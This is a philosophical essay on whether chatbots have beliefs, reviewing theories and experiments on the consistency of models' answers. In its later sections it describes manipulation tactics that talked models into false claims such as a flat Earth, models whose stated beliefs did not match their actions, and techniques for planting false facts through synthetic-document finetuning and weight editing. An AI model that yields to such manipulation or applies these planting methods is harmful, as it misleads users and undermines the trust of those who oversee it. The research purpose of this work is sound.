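Suppose a chatbot is not conscious but says everything a believer would say and draws every conclusion a believer would draw. It then matches much of the pattern that Schwitzgebel's account requires, but none of the part that involves feeling. It feels no surprise when it finds that it was wrong, and no confidence when it answers. It is therefore at best an in-between believer. Better reasoning or more reliable answers would not change this, because they would improve only the parts of the pattern that it already matches.

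Learning more about the chatbot would not change this, though the chatbot might come closer to full belief in some cases than in others. Believing that Napoleon died on St Helena seems to involve much less feeling than finding plaid dungarees hideous, so a chatbot without feelings would be missing less of the pattern for the Napoleon belief.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini doubt that belief requires consciousness. They imagine meeting an advanced species of aliens. We could plausibly know that the aliens had beliefs while remaining unsure whether they were conscious, which would be strange if consciousness were part of believing. Schwitzgebel could answer that we would know only that they had beliefs*, and that we would call these beliefs because we normally assume that anything so sophisticated has feelings. Both descriptions fit the example, so it doesn't settle whether belief requires consciousness.

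Shevlin leaves consciousness aside, noting that psychologists routinely discuss unconscious attitudes and biases. A liberal dispositionalist can accept unconscious attitudes in a person, who still has many dispositions to feel, and say that a being with no feelings is a different case. Schwitzgebel says that if only behaviour counts, language models may soon have beliefs and perhaps already do. If consciousness counts too, we cannot say whether a chatbot fully believes anything until we know whether it is conscious, and we cannot learn that from the fact that it predicts tokens.

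### Whether a chatbot's states aim at truth

Another argument from design concerns what beliefs are supposed to do. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) compare believing that one is the head chef at a French restaurant with imagining it. There is nothing wrong with imagining this if it is false, but a false belief is defective, even if it makes the person more confident in the kitchen. Philosophers often express this idea by saying that belief aims at truth.

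Hofweber and colleagues argue that a model trained only to predict text has no states that aim at truth, even if some of its states represent the world. Training adjusts those states so that the model's probabilities match the text. A state serves its purpose if it improves this match, whether or not it is true. If most writers repeated the myth that Napoleon was unusually short, a model that represented him as short might predict their sentences better than one that represented his height correctly. Even if the model had an accurate picture of the world, the picture would be only a means to prediction, and a simpler, false picture that predicted just as well would not be defective.

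This last step is doubtful. Natural selection favoured hearts because they helped animals survive and reproduce, but a heart's function is still to pump blood. Selection presumably shaped people's capacity for belief because it helped our ancestors survive, and false beliefs can sometimes help with that too. If a state could aim only at the final goal of the process that shaped it, human beliefs would not aim at truth either. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that training to predict words may similarly select for states that track the world. That would not show that these states aim at truth, but the fact that they serve prediction would not rule it out.

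In any case, Hofweber and colleagues don't extend their conclusion to chatbots in general. They describe three ways in which a model's states might acquire the aim of truth:

- Developers can fine-tune the model on human ratings that reward truthful answers.
- They can connect it to a camera or another source of perception, so that its states respond to what is there.
- They can train it on text that they have chosen because it is true. Text that merely happens to be mostly true would not be enough, because the aim depends on what the states are supposed to do.

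Hofweber and colleagues see a difficulty with the ratings because people reward what they think is true. But human learning has a similar problem, since parents and teachers correct children according to their own beliefs.

Cappelen and Dever argue that training on ordinary text can give a language model the aim of tracking the truth. A heart gets its purpose from evolution, and an orange juicer gets its purpose from its designer. Neither explanation fits a language model well, because it has no ancestors and nobody chooses its individual weights. But they think its training history can play the same role, because training keeps weights that score well and changes those that score badly. The people who wrote the text were mostly trying to say true things, and their millions of separate intentions produced a largely true body of text. Cappelen and Dever conclude that a network trained to produce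 similar text has this aim.

The weak point of this argument is that this stage of training scores the model on predicting the text, whether or not the text is true. If an author makes a mistake or writes fiction, the model scores better by predicting the author's words than by predicting the truth. Cappelen and Dever compare the model with children, who also learn from largely truthful talk. But adults correct children who say false things, while this stage of training corrects the model only for departing from the text. Fine-tuning for truthfulness is therefore a better source for the aim of truth, though the writers' intentions may help to explain why so much of what the model learns is true.

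The philosopher Emma Borg objects that chatbots produce plausible falsehoods and invent evidence for them, which suggests that they aim at plausibility rather than truth. Cappelen and Dever reply that people are also biased and careless with the truth, and we still think people aim at it. They are right that a speaker can have an aim and fail to reach it. But this doesn't show that chatbots aim at truth, and a system that aimed only at plausibility would make the same kind of errors.

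Hernandez Flowerman draws a more sceptical conclusion than Hofweber and colleagues. She argues that if belief has a norm of truth, even one that is only part of the concept of belief, then language models cannot have beliefs, given their structure. Her argument does not work against philosophers who deny any such norm. They can say that true beliefs are valuable simply because people find them useful or interesting.

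The truth-aim argument also has a more general conflict with superficial accounts. Two chatbots could have the same weights even if one was fine-tuned for truthfulness and the other was produced by a freak accident in a computer. Their internal workings and responses would be identical. If a system gets the aim of truth from its history, only the fine-tuned chatbot could have beliefs. A superficialist would reject this and look for the aim in what a chatbot does, such as whether it checks doubtful claims and withdraws those shown to be false.

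### A wider kind of belief

Shevlin suggests that the dispute between deep and superficial accounts may partly reflect different aims. Psychologists who study human belief have good reason to look for the mechanism that people share. Someone who wants to understand intelligent systems in general might look for a broader category that includes human belief and whatever resembles it in chatbots.

He compares this to vision. Light changes the voltage across certain cells in a vertebrate's eye in one direction. Insects and molluscs have a different type of cell, in which light changes the voltage in the other direction. A theory of vertebrate vision has to include the first type of cell. A theory of animal vision has to cover both types, so it is more abstract, but it is still a scientific theory. Similarly, a chatbot could lack human belief and still have belief of the wider kind. This differs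 from adopting a superficial account, because the wider kind might include requirements on internal processing, as long as people and chatbots both met them.

The obvious objection is that the kind might become too wide and include the chess computers that Dennett was willing to count as believers. Many people would take this as a sign of a mistake.

Shevlin replies that whatever people and chess computers have in common is probably too general to explain much. A chess computer's "beliefs" are only about chess, and it can use them only to choose moves. A chatbot has belief-like states about almost every subject that people write about. It can combine them to reach new conclusions, and when it runs as an agent, they guide its actions. This is a real difference, but breadth alone cannot be what matters, since an encyclopedia covers more subjects than most people know about. The ability to combine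 information across subjects matters more, and how well chatbots do this is an empirical question.

Shevlin's other reply is to treat belief as a matter of degree along several dimensions, such as how well a state responds to evidence, how freely it combines with other states in inference, and how much feeling it involves. Human beliefs already vary in these ways. Religious convictions are often tied to emotion and identity, while a belief about where someone left their glasses comes and goes without much effect. People with Capgras delusion are convinced that an impostor has replaced a close relative, but they often cannot explain who did it or why. The philosopher Andy Egan thinks such delusions may be halfway between belief and imagination.

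On this picture, a chatbot's states could resemble human beliefs in how they combine but differ in how long they last and whether they involve feeling. A chess computer's states would resemble human beliefs much less. However, a list of dimensions would show that there is a scientific kind only if the dimensions went together in some regular way, so that finding one feature of belief in a new system gave researchers reason to expect others. Shevlin admits that the search may fail, or may find only that we can usefully interpret both people and chatbots as believers, as interpretationists already held.

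## Tests of whether chatbots behave consistently as believers

On a superficial account, a single correct answer shows belief only if it belongs to a wider pattern of responses. Researchers can test for this pattern without looking inside the model, by checking whether a chatbot that makes a claim about Paris, a patient or the shape of the Earth goes on to answer, infer and choose as if the claim were true.

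### Five conditions for belief*

Schwitzgebel suggests that a language model believes* a proposition, whether or not it is conscious, if it roughly meets five conditions:

- When someone asks directly, it consistently states the proposition or something equivalent.
- It often states the proposition, or things that fit with it, when the proposition is relevant to something else it is writing.
- It rarely denies the proposition, claims not to know it, or denies what obviously follows from it and the model's other beliefs*.
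- When the proposition and its other beliefs* obviously imply something that matters to what it is about to write, it commonly writes that too, or enters a state that makes it more likely to do so later.
- These tendencies are fairly stable unless new evidence against the proposition comes up.

The fourth condition mentions an internal state, but the account remains superficial because only the text that state produces matters. Words such as "commonly" and "fairly" are deliberately vague to allow for borderline cases.

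A chatbot that believes* that Paris is the capital of France should say so when asked. It should also tell a visitor who wants to see the French parliament to go to Paris, and correct a user who says the capital is Lyon. Schwitzgebel thinks the models of early 2025 already did very well on common knowledge of this kind.

Schwitzgebel's other example is the claim that cobalt is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. On 11 March 2025, he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, which element is in that position, and it answered iron. It then explained that manganese has atomic number 25, so the element two places along has number 27, which it again said was iron. Finally, it listed iron as number 26 and cobalt as number 27, and concluded that the answer was cobalt. On other occasions it simply got the question right or wrong. Schwitzgebel concluded that the model probably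 had no belief* about the two elements' relative positions.

A representationalist could describe the same answer differently. The list at the end was correct, so the model may have stored each element's atomic number without storing the differences between them. It would then have had to work out the answer, and it named an element before doing so. On that reading, the model might have had separate beliefs about manganese and cobalt, and the mistake would show only that it hadn't yet combined them.

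Claude 3.7 Sonnet is long out of date, so its answer illustrates inconsistency but doesn't show how consistent today's chatbots are. A correct answer from a newer model wouldn't be enough to show that the model is consistent, because most of the conditions are about what else it says. For example, it would also have to deny that iron is two places to the right of manganese, and say that manganese is two places to the left of cobalt.

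Belief* can also explain mistakes. Schwitzgebel imagines a robot that helps nurses and fetches pills from a drawer. If somebody moves the pills while it is away, the robot will roll to the old drawer, tell people that the pills are there, and perhaps ask who moved them. Saying that the robot believes* the pills are still in the drawer is useful because it explains all three responses.

The philosopher David Chalmers uses a similar term in the abstract of a Simons Foundation talk, *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, where he describes chatbots as having "quasi-beliefs". *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon 2025) quotes his definition, which says that a system quasi-believes something if an observer can use a suitable method to interpret its behaviour as that of a believer. Interpretationists define belief itself this way, but Chalmers defines only quasi-belief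 this way and leaves open whether quasi-beliefs are beliefs.

Quasi-beliefs are easier to have than beliefs*. Chalmers says that even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map has them about the shape of the apartment. The vacuum cleaner wouldn't come close to meeting Schwitzgebel's conditions, which require a range of statements and inferences. Congdon objects that the term hardly separates today's chatbots from ELIZA, a very simple chatbot from the 1960s. He also objects that an instruction to play a villain can reverse a model's quasi-beliefs at once, and he would prefer to say that the model predicts what a character would say. The second objection is more serious, because a quasi-belief that changes with every prompt wouldn't help anyone predict what the model will do next. Experiments can test whether chatbots are really that changeable.

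### One hidden number behind sixteen answers

The most direct test so far comes from Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They asked whether an observer who has seen some of a model's answers about a case can work out how strongly it believes something, and use that to predict its other answers. They tested nine models on 500 cases in each of three settings:

- **Kidney disease.** Each case was a patient's profile from a US health survey, such as that of a 70-year-old man with no diabetes, high blood pressure or heart disease. The unknown was whether the patient had chronic kidney disease.
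- **Werewolf.** In this game, players with hidden roles try to work out who among them is a werewolf. Each case was the record of an unfinished game, and the unknown was whether a particular player was a werewolf.
- **Social science.** Each case described two versions of a survey experiment. The unknown was whether the average result would be higher in the first version than in the second.

For every case, they gave the model 16 prompts. Three asked how likely the unknown was, one as a number, one on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and one as a choice between five ranges. The other 13 asked for a yes-or-no decision. One asked only for the decision, such as whether to screen the patient. Four told the model to say yes if the probability was above a certain threshold, four offered a bet, and four described how bad each of the two possible mistakes would be.

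Smolin and Wilder matched these last three groups. For example, they told the model to screen a patient if the probability of disease was at least 20 per cent. They also offered it a bet that won four points if the patient had the disease and lost one point otherwise, and described a situation in which missing a case was four times as bad as screening a healthy patient. Anyone who wants only the best average result should say yes to all three when the probability is above 20 per cent and no when it is below.

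They then assumed that, for each case, the model has a single degree of belief, *z*, between 0 and 1. For a yes-or-no prompt, the chance that the model says yes depends on *z* as follows:

logit Pr(*a* = 1 | *z*) = α + β · logit(*z*)

Here *a* = 1 means the model answers yes. The logit of a probability *p* is the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). It is zero when *p* is one half, negative below that and positive above it. Smolin and Wilder estimate α and β for each prompt from the data. They require β to be positive, so that a stronger belief always makes a yes more likely. A large β means the model switches sharply from no to yes as *z* rises.

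Suppose that α is 5.5 and β is 4 for the prompt with the 20 per cent threshold. If the model's degree of belief *z* that a patient has kidney disease is 0.3, then logit(*z*) is about −0.85. The right-hand side is 5.5 − 3.4 = 2.1, which corresponds to an 89 per cent chance of recommending screening. If *z* is 0.1, the right-hand side is about −3.3, and the chance is only 4 per cent. The model switches at a *z* of about 0.2, which matches the threshold in the prompt. A model with an α of 1.4 and a β of 1 would switch at about the same point, but its decisions would depend much more loosely on its degree of belief. It would recommend screening 63 per cent of the time when *z* is 0.3 and 31 per cent of the time when *z* is 0.1.

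The formula's simplicity matters because if Smolin and Wilder had allowed any relationship at all between *z* and the answers, one number could have encoded any behaviour, however chaotic. In a blog post, Wilder explains that a system can be perfectly predictable without having beliefs, and that we can make sense of any behaviour by attributing strange enough beliefs and desires. Attributing beliefs is informative only if those beliefs have to lead to action roughly as a rational agent's would.

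Smolin and Wilder estimated the formulas from one set of cases and tested them on others. For each new case, they inferred *z* from the three answers about likelihood and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. One measure of accuracy was how often the predictions put cases in the right order, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the most capable models, the predictions scored between 0.8 and 0.95 on this measure and explained 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in the models' answers. Predictions for less capable models scored much lower, and those models' decisions depended only weakly on *z*.

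In a harder test, Smolin and Wilder predicted answers to a kind of prompt that the formulas had never covered. For example, they estimated the formulas from the thresholds and costs, then used them to predict the bets. They also estimated the formulas in two settings and predicted answers in the third, and then combined the two tests. To do this, they used the same α and β for every prompt and included the threshold that each prompt implied. For the most capable models, the ordering score stayed close to 1 and the predictions still explained about 60 to 80 per cent of the variation, but accuracy fell considerably for the less capable models.

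They also checked whether one hidden number per case was enough. Neither a version with two numbers per case nor one with more flexible curves predicted any better. For the best models, asking for a probability gave over 90 per cent of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. So a strong model's stated probability, such as a 30 per cent chance that a patient has kidney disease, is a good guide to what it will recommend.

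On an interpretationist account, these results are good evidence that the stronger models have degrees of belief about patients, players and experiments. They also answer part of Congdon's objection, since what a model says in reply to one prompt helps predict what it does in reply to another. For a liberal dispositionalist, they are at most evidence of belief*, because nothing in the experiment concerns feeling.

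However, the experiment covers only some of Schwitzgebel's conditions. The models had to judge cases from information in the prompt, much as a doctor forms a first impression from a patient's notes. Cynthia, by contrast, has her belief about her fridge before anyone asks. Smolin and Wilder also didn't test whether the models would keep their judgements when someone argued with them. When a model wrote out different reasoning about the same case, its later estimates often differed too, which raises the question of what would have the belief.

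### Probabilities that don't add up

Other researchers have tested whether chatbots' degrees of belief obey the rules of probability. Suppose someone thinks there is a 70 per cent chance of rain tomorrow and a 50 per cent chance that it will stay dry. They should be willing to pay 70p for a ticket worth £1 if it rains, and 50p for a ticket worth £1 if it doesn't. Buying both tickets would mean spending £1.20 to win £1, whatever the weather. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and they call a person's degrees of belief coherent if nobody can make a Dutch book against that person.

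Chatbots often make inconsistent forecasts. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers asked models to forecast logically related events, such as an event and its opposite, and measured how much an opponent could gain from the inconsistencies. These were substantial even in models that reasoned at length before answering. But more consistent models also made more accurate forecasts, and researchers have reduced such inconsistencies through training.

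*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) proposes testing whether a model's probability forecasts are coherent within one chat and across separate chats. Coherence across separate chats suggests the model would be coherent whenever someone asked, but within one chat it may just be adjusting each number to fit the earlier ones. A dispositionalist should care more about the separate chats, because a belief is supposed to last from one question to the next.

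Some models also change their estimates without new information to justify it. Suppose a model gives an answer a 60 per cent chance of being right, then generates further data itself and takes these into account. Its estimate may rise or fall on any one occasion, but it should average 60 per cent across many, because data the model generates contain no new information about the world. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) explains that learning by Bayes's rule from data whose order doesn't matter requires this average to stay the same, and that language models violate this requirement in controlled experiments.

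People don't do much better, so these results are not a strong argument against belief in chatbots. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) summarises research showing that people's probability estimates for a claim and its opposite usually add up to about 100 per cent, but that the total tends to be higher when they divide the possibilities into three or more. People also think an event more likely when somebody spells out the ways it could happen. For example, they might give "a death from natural causes" a lower probability than "a death from heart disease, cancer or some other natural cause". Language models make similar mistakes.

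Perfect coherence is also an unreasonably strict standard. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) used probes, which are classifiers that read a model's activations, to estimate the probabilities a model assigns to a statement being true, false or neither. It then checked whether these estimates satisfied four rules at once. At best, the estimates for about one pair of statements in 500 did. But they had to satisfy every rule almost exactly, and even a small probability of falsehood for a statement the model takes to be true could break one. People would also fail such a test, and we still say that they have beliefs.

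### Saying one thing and doing another

A mismatch between what a chatbot says and what it does may be a bigger problem. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) suggests that part of what "belief" and "desire" mean is that we tend to do what we believe will get us what we want. Someone can get their probabilities wrong and still believe things, but it would be hard to say what a person believed if their actions had no connection with anything they said.

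*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) looks for this mismatch in a simple world with walls, a key, a door and a goal. After a model chooses a move, the researchers give it the same scene again and ask up to 38 questions about it, such as whether it has the key, whether there is a wall to the north, and what would happen if it moved in each direction. In three of the cases they describe, the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked, even though it had chosen to go that way.

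We can't tell from three cases how common this is, but they are useful examples. An interpretationist can't easily say both that the model believed the way was blocked and that it was trying to get somewhere. A dispositionalist might call this an in-between case, like that of Ben, who knows that the bridge has closed but drives to it the next morning. A representationalist would want to know whether the model had already worked out that the way was blocked when it chose the move, or did so only when the researchers asked.

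Framing can also make a chatbot's actions differ from its words. In Smolin and Wilder's experiment, the weaker models often needed a higher degree of belief to say yes to a bet than to say yes to an equivalent rule. They might, for example, call an event 60 per cent likely but turn down a bet on it at two to one. A person who dislikes gambling might do the same, so this doesn't show that the models had no degree of belief. Their decisions still varied with *z* in each framing, though they didn't switch at the thresholds in the prompts. Framing had little effect on the strongest models.

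Yamin and colleagues (2026) developed another test in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. If a model's stated probability that a patient is ill expresses everything it has concluded about the patient, then its decision should contain no further information about whether the patient is ill. Suppose the model gives two patients the same probability but chooses to treat only one, and in such pairs the treated patient turns out to be ill more often. The model must then have used information that its stated probability left out. According to Wilder, who worked on the paper, strong models come close to passing this test but don't pass it completely. Yamin and colleagues also point out that someone can honestly report beliefs, and act on them, even if the beliefs break the rules of probability.

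*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found that the confidence a model expresses in an answer is more closely related to whether it will stand by the answer than to whether the answer is right. On a superficial account, this counts slightly in favour of belief, because a belief ought to predict what the believer will do whether or not it is true. The weaker relation to correctness is a problem for anyone who uses a chatbot's confidence to judge its accuracy, but it may not be evidence against belief, since people also act on false beliefs.

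### Giving way without evidence

Schwitzgebel's fifth condition requires a belief* to be fairly stable without new evidence. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tested this in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, using claims that models ought to keep if they keep any. Schwitzgebel cites an earlier version of the paper, *Do LLMs Have Beliefs?*, as a possible exception to his view that models are stable on common knowledge.

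Sokol and colleagues tried to persuade models that the Earth is flat, that the Moon landing was fake, that evolution is false, that 2 + 2 = 5, and that Barcelona is the capital of Spain. They offered no evidence for these claims. Instead, they told the models that learning patterns from data had given them no real knowledge, and asked them to trust the user as a friend or partner. They also used a model's concessions against it and criticised the way it argued. They counted a model as giving way if it endorsed the false claim or openly suspended judgement about the true one.

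In the autumn of 2025, all eight models tested gave in on every claim, usually within three to eight turns. GPT-4o agreed that the Earth was flat and described the horizon as the edge of a vast plain. The claim that Barcelona is the capital of Spain is especially relevant to Schwitzgebel's example, because a model that can be talked out of Madrid could presumably also be talked out of Paris as the capital of France. By his fifth condition, these models' beliefs* about capitals were less secure than they seemed when nobody was challenging them.

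Sokol and colleagues tested eight newer models in February 2026, and several were much harder to persuade. In their supplementary results, GPT-5-mini gave way on all five claims, while the larger GPT-5.2 gave way on none in 65 turns. GPT-5.2 offered to assume that the Earth is flat for the sake of the conversation but refused to say that it was true. Claude Opus 4.6 described the manipulation step by step, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 ended the conversation. Gemini 3 Pro agreed that evolution was false, then took it back when the user kept pressing.

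But Sokol and colleagues got even the most resistant models to give way by using more elaborate arguments. They also told GPT-5.2 to adopt a "friendly" personality and argued with it about the Moon landing. It eventually said that it could not justify any exact degree of confidence that the landing had happened, but would say 50 per cent if it had to give a number.

This is a strange thing to say about the Moon landing, but it isn't the same as saying that the landing was fake. Philosophy students sometimes concede that they can't prove they have hands, and David Hume admitted that his sceptical doubts seemed ridiculous after dinner and a game of backgammon. We still think Hume had beliefs about the dinner table, because we look at what people do once the argument is over. Sokol and colleagues didn't test, for example, whether a model that had accepted a flat Earth would still plan a flight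 over the North Pole. They told the models not to play along, but they accept that a model might have done it without saying so.

The results also don't show how often models give way, because a model counted as giving way if it did so in at least one of five runs. Sokol and colleagues didn't put any people through the same conversations, but they predict that people would more often concede that they couldn't answer an argument and keep the belief anyway. None of the models did this at the point where it gave way. They seemed to hold out until they ran out of replies, and then give way. If people do behave differently, this pattern is more interesting than the number of turns, because it suggests that the models treat the shape of the Earth as something to debate.

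The conclusions of *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* have also become more cautious. The abstract of the March 2026 version said that all current models fall short of human-level cognition. The later version says only that the models didn't reliably protect these five claims under these conditions, and that they may still have other core beliefs. Both versions are about whether some beliefs are more basic than others. A chatbot could lack core beliefs and still have ordinary ones, like Cynthia's belief about her beer, which she would give up as soon as somebody told her the fridge was empty.

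### How consistent a believer has to be

A superficial account needs a standard that people can meet, since they are the clearest examples of believers. People misjudge probabilities, respond to framing, and act against what they say. But the standard can't be too low. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini note that some versions of "pure" interpretationism, on which being interpretable as a believer is enough for belief, might imply that thermometers have beliefs. "Supplemented" versions avoid this by adding conditions.

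A reasonable standard is to expect about as much consistency from a chatbot as from a person who believes the same thing. We expect a lot when the belief is about the capital of France, and would doubt that a man believed it was Paris if he named Lyon every third time we asked. We expect much less when the belief is about the chance that a stranger has kidney disease, because few people would give exactly the same number twice. By this standard, the rain example is hardly a reason to deny that a chatbot has beliefs, since people make similar mistakes. A better reason is a chatbot saying within a few lines both that element 27 is iron and that it is cobalt.

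Chalmers suggests that a model that reliably gives the same wrong answer has a false belief. If its answer depends on how someone asks, it may be an in-between case, or it may believe different things in different contexts. A chatbot that always dated a battle to the same wrong year, and used that year to work out the generals' ages, would therefore be a better candidate for belief than one that gave the right year half the time.

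The standard can also depend on why we are asking. Schwitzgebel thinks it is enough if attributing a belief* works well for the purpose at hand. Someone planning a holiday can safely say that a chatbot knows where Madrid is, even if persistent argument could get it to give the wrong location. A hospital considering a chatbot to screen patients would have to check how it behaves when patients argue with it, and whether its recommendation changes when a doctor rewords the question.

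A deep theorist can accept all of these results and still ask what produces them. Smolin and Wilder's 16 prompts about a patient all contained the same profile, so a system could answer them using 16 separate formulas, one for each prompt, that each accurately estimate the risk of kidney disease from the patient's age, weight and so on. The answers would agree with one another, and a single number would predict them well. But nothing in the system would represent the patient's risk and guide all 16 answers, so a representationalist would say that the system as a whole had no belief about that risk, even if the answers agreed perfectly.

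The models in the experiment also wrote out their reasoning before each answer. A strong model may often have written a probability and then compared it with the threshold in the prompt. A representationalist could count that written number as a representation that guides the decision, but would still have to ask what led the model to write a similar number for each separate prompt. Smolin and Wilder leave open whether belief needs a particular kind of internal state. They see their method as a way to specify the behaviour that researchers should then try to explain through the models' internal workings.

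Goldstein and Levinstein think nearly every theory explains belief by some combination of internal representations and dispositions to act. They found strong evidence that language models have the representations, but thought it was still unclear whether the models' dispositions were stable enough. Smolin and Wilder's results strengthen the case for stable dispositions, at least for single decisions by capable models. For a representationalist, it then matters whether the representations researchers have found produce the consistent answers.

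## Experiments that plant false facts in a model

Smolin and Wilder studied judgements that their models already made. It is hard to tell how a model came to give consistent answers about something like Paris, because its training data contained so many sentences about Paris that it could have learned each answer separately. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a false fact, because they know what they added and can ask about consequences that the added material didn't mention. They can also put the same questions to an unaltered copy of the model.

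Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, planted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. They define belief depth as how far a planted fact behaves like one the model learned in its original training. They measure it by checking whether the model uses the fact in related contexts, keeps to it under challenge and self-scrutiny, and represents it internally the way it represents things it really knows. On a superficial account, using the fact widely and keeping to it are part of believing it, while only a deep account needs the evidence from inside the model.

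The facts ranged from plausible to absurd. Some were denials of events that happened after the model's training data ended, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria. Others were false accounts of earlier events, including a 2022 vote in Kansas on removing abortion rights from the state constitution. A few were technical claims that only an expert would doubt, such as that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. Nine were obviously false, including that gravity follows an inverse cube law and that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F (about 230°C) instead of the usual 350°F. For each fact, Slocum and colleagues wrote a several-paragraph description of a world in which it was true.

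### Three ways to plant a fact

The simplest method is to state the false fact in the prompt. Slocum and colleagues had Claude write 20 persuasive prompts for each fact and used the one that worked best. Prompting doesn't change the model's weights, so the fact can affect the model only while it is in the context window.

The second method edits the weights directly. The researchers used a technique called AlphaEdit, which works on short statements with a subject and an object, such as "the optimal temperature for cake baking is 350°F". It has three steps:

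- Find a layer of the network that the model relies on to recall the old fact.
- Record the activations at that layer for the subject, the old object (350°F) and the new one (450°F).
- Calculate a change to that layer's weights that makes the subject lead to the new object. To protect the model's other knowledge, the change must not affect how the layer handles a large sample of text from Wikipedia.

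The third method, synthetic document finetuning, trains the model further on invented documents. Another model lists kinds of document, such as textbooks and news articles, generates ideas for each kind, then writes and revises documents that all treat the false fact as true. Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 documents per fact, each about 500 tokens long, and mixed in the same number of ordinary web pages. Llama then learned to predict this text, much as in its original training.

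A model trained only on the synthetic documents tends to bring up its new fact too often. For example, one model that had learned a false story about the drug Relyvrio mentioned it when asked how to choose a career in healthcare policy. Adding web pages to the training data reduces this problem. So does starting each synthetic document with a short tag that the model is given as input but not trained to produce. The model then learns to bring up the subject mainly when the tag is there. This matters on a dispositional account, because someone who believed the story about Relyvrio wouldn't mention it in every conversation about healthcare.

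### One fact through three measures

Slocum and colleagues tested how far the claim about cakes had spread by giving the model tasks that depended on it indirectly. The model had to write code for a smart oven, describe safety procedures in commercial bakeries, and estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment, since hotter ovens wear out differently. Another model judged whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one, and the researchers left out unclear answers.

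They then tested how well the claim held up. They told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense. They also asked it to find the errors in a passage that agreed with the planted fact, and had another model argue against it for four turns. In a separate test, they made Qwen3-32B, a model that reasons before answering, reason for longer. In one case its reasoning mentioned that 350°F was common advice for cakes, but its final answer was still 450°F. Across the six facts in that test, the model switched between the planted claim and the true one partway through its reasoning in at most 10 per cent of cases.

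For the internal measure, Slocum and colleagues trained a probe on Llama's activations for ordinary true and false statements, then applied it to statements about the planted fact. The planting counted as successful if the probe classified the 450°F statement as true and the 350°F statement as false. They report these results by group, and the plainly false facts, including the one about cakes, did worst.

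The three methods produced very different results:

| Method | Spread | Resistance to challenge | Result of the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Wide | Weak | Usually classified as true, unless plainly false |
| Weight editing | Slight | Weak | Rarely classified as true |
| Synthetic documents | Wide, but less so for plainly false facts | Strong, except for some plainly false facts | Usually classified as true, unless plainly false |

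Kansas voters rejected the amendment, but the planted story was that it had narrowly passed. When told to answer according to what it actually believed, the model given the story in a prompt said that the amendment had failed. The model trained on documents said that it had passed, and defended this in a debate by citing high turnout in rural counties. Slocum and colleagues also put models in situations where a false answer could cause real harm. A model that was only pretending often went back to the truth, while the trained model was more likely to keep to the planted fact. A superficialist can use this difference in resistance to separate belief from pretence without looking inside either model.

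Trained models were much less likely to keep to the planted facts when the true account was presented as a web search result. Schwitzgebel's conditions require a belief to be stable only when no new evidence comes up, so on those conditions this isn't evidence against belief. But false search results had a similar effect on an untrained model, so these models may defer to any source that looks authoritative.

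The training documents also had to be varied. When Slocum and colleagues trained a model on 40,000 paraphrases of the same description, it answered direct questions about as well as it did with varied documents, but did much worse on the indirect tests. Direct questions alone would not have shown the difference between a model that could repeat the fact and one that could use it. The varied documents were all in English, yet models trained on them gave the same false answers in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, so they hadn't just memorised English sentences.

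The best predictor of whether planting a fact would succeed was the probability the model gave the false answer before training. This probability explained about 60 per cent of the variation on most measures, much more than the model's own rating of how plausible the fact was. Planting worked at least as well in larger models as in smaller ones, though the study tested none more capable than the GPT-4.1 family.

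### Why editing the weights worked so badly

Weight edits often changed only one aspect or consequence of a fact. For example, Slocum and colleagues planted the claim that traders unconsciously favour prices related to the Fibonacci sequence, then asked the models whether a finance degree should include more psychology. The models that had learned the claim from a prompt or from documents used it to argue for more psychology, but the edited model didn't mention it. Strong representationalists might have expected weight editing to work best, because if a model has a discrete record of a fact, such as the temperature for baking cakes, overwriting that record should change everything that depends on it.

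On a dispositional account, these edits changed too few of the model's tendencies to give it a belief. Their failure doesn't show that models have no discrete records, since AlphaEdit may have missed the relevant ones. AlphaEdit suits short associations, such as a country and its capital, better than complicated stories. It identifies a subject by the activations at its last token, which also carry information about the earlier part of the sentence. In a long sentence, the edit may attach the new fact to the wording instead of the subject. If the sentence is too short, as in "the amendment passed by 52%–48%", nothing connects it to the rest of the story. Making more edits, with each claim worded in several ways, didn't reliably help.

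Even a perfect edit to one fact might leave related beliefs unchanged. Someone who stores "Paris is the capital of France" and "the French parliament is in Paris" separately could revise one without the other. A representationalist who thinks that people keep beliefs in separate stores should expect some of these failures. They are therefore a problem mainly for the idea that a model stores each fact once and works out everything else from that record.

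### Documents that say they are false

Slocum and colleagues also tested whether a model would learn a claim from documents that labeled it false. They began every document with a notice that the document was synthetic and intended to make language models believe something false. A second version of the notice also listed the false parts. Both versions weakened the models' belief in the plainly false facts but had little or no effect on their belief in the more plausible ones. When asked directly, the models could easily identify the documents as untrustworthy from the notice.

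How a text is marked as false may affect how much of it a model learns. *gabeorosan's shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, describes informal experiments in which models mostly ignored a plain statement that a document was false. They learned less of the false content if the text named a well-known fiction writer as its author, or if a credible expert denied the claim. gabeorosan suggests that this is because such framings are closer to ordinary training data.

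Models can also learn to pretend. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on conversations that each began with an instruction saying that certain facts were false but that the model must act as if they were true. When they later removed the instruction, the model no longer treated the facts as true. They think the training changed how the model plays a role but not how it usually answers. The same instruction was less effective at the top of documents, which don't cast the model as a speaker.

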